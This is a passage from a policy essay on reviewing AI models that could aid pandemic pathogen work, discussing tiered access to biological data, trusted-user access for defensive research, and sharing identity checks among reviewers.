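The objection is convincing against reviewing every model, but weaker against reviewing only the few that could help with pandemic pathogens, because a mistake there could do enormous harm and the review would affect few researchers. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's strategy, told Axios that the country should build large new biological datasets to help cure diseases, with tiered access for the data most open to misuse. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers give trusted users access for safe and defensive work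 before opening tools more widely. Both ideas could protect defensive research if somebody can approve new users within days.

Reviewers could save time by accepting one another's work. A vaccine laboratory that has proved its identity to a model's host should not have to prove it again to the DNA supplier. But if every organisation relied on the first identity check, a mistake in that check would get past all of them. A good compromise would be for reviewers to share facts that are slow to establish, such as who a person is and where they work, but judge independently whether the model, sequence or experiment is dangerous.
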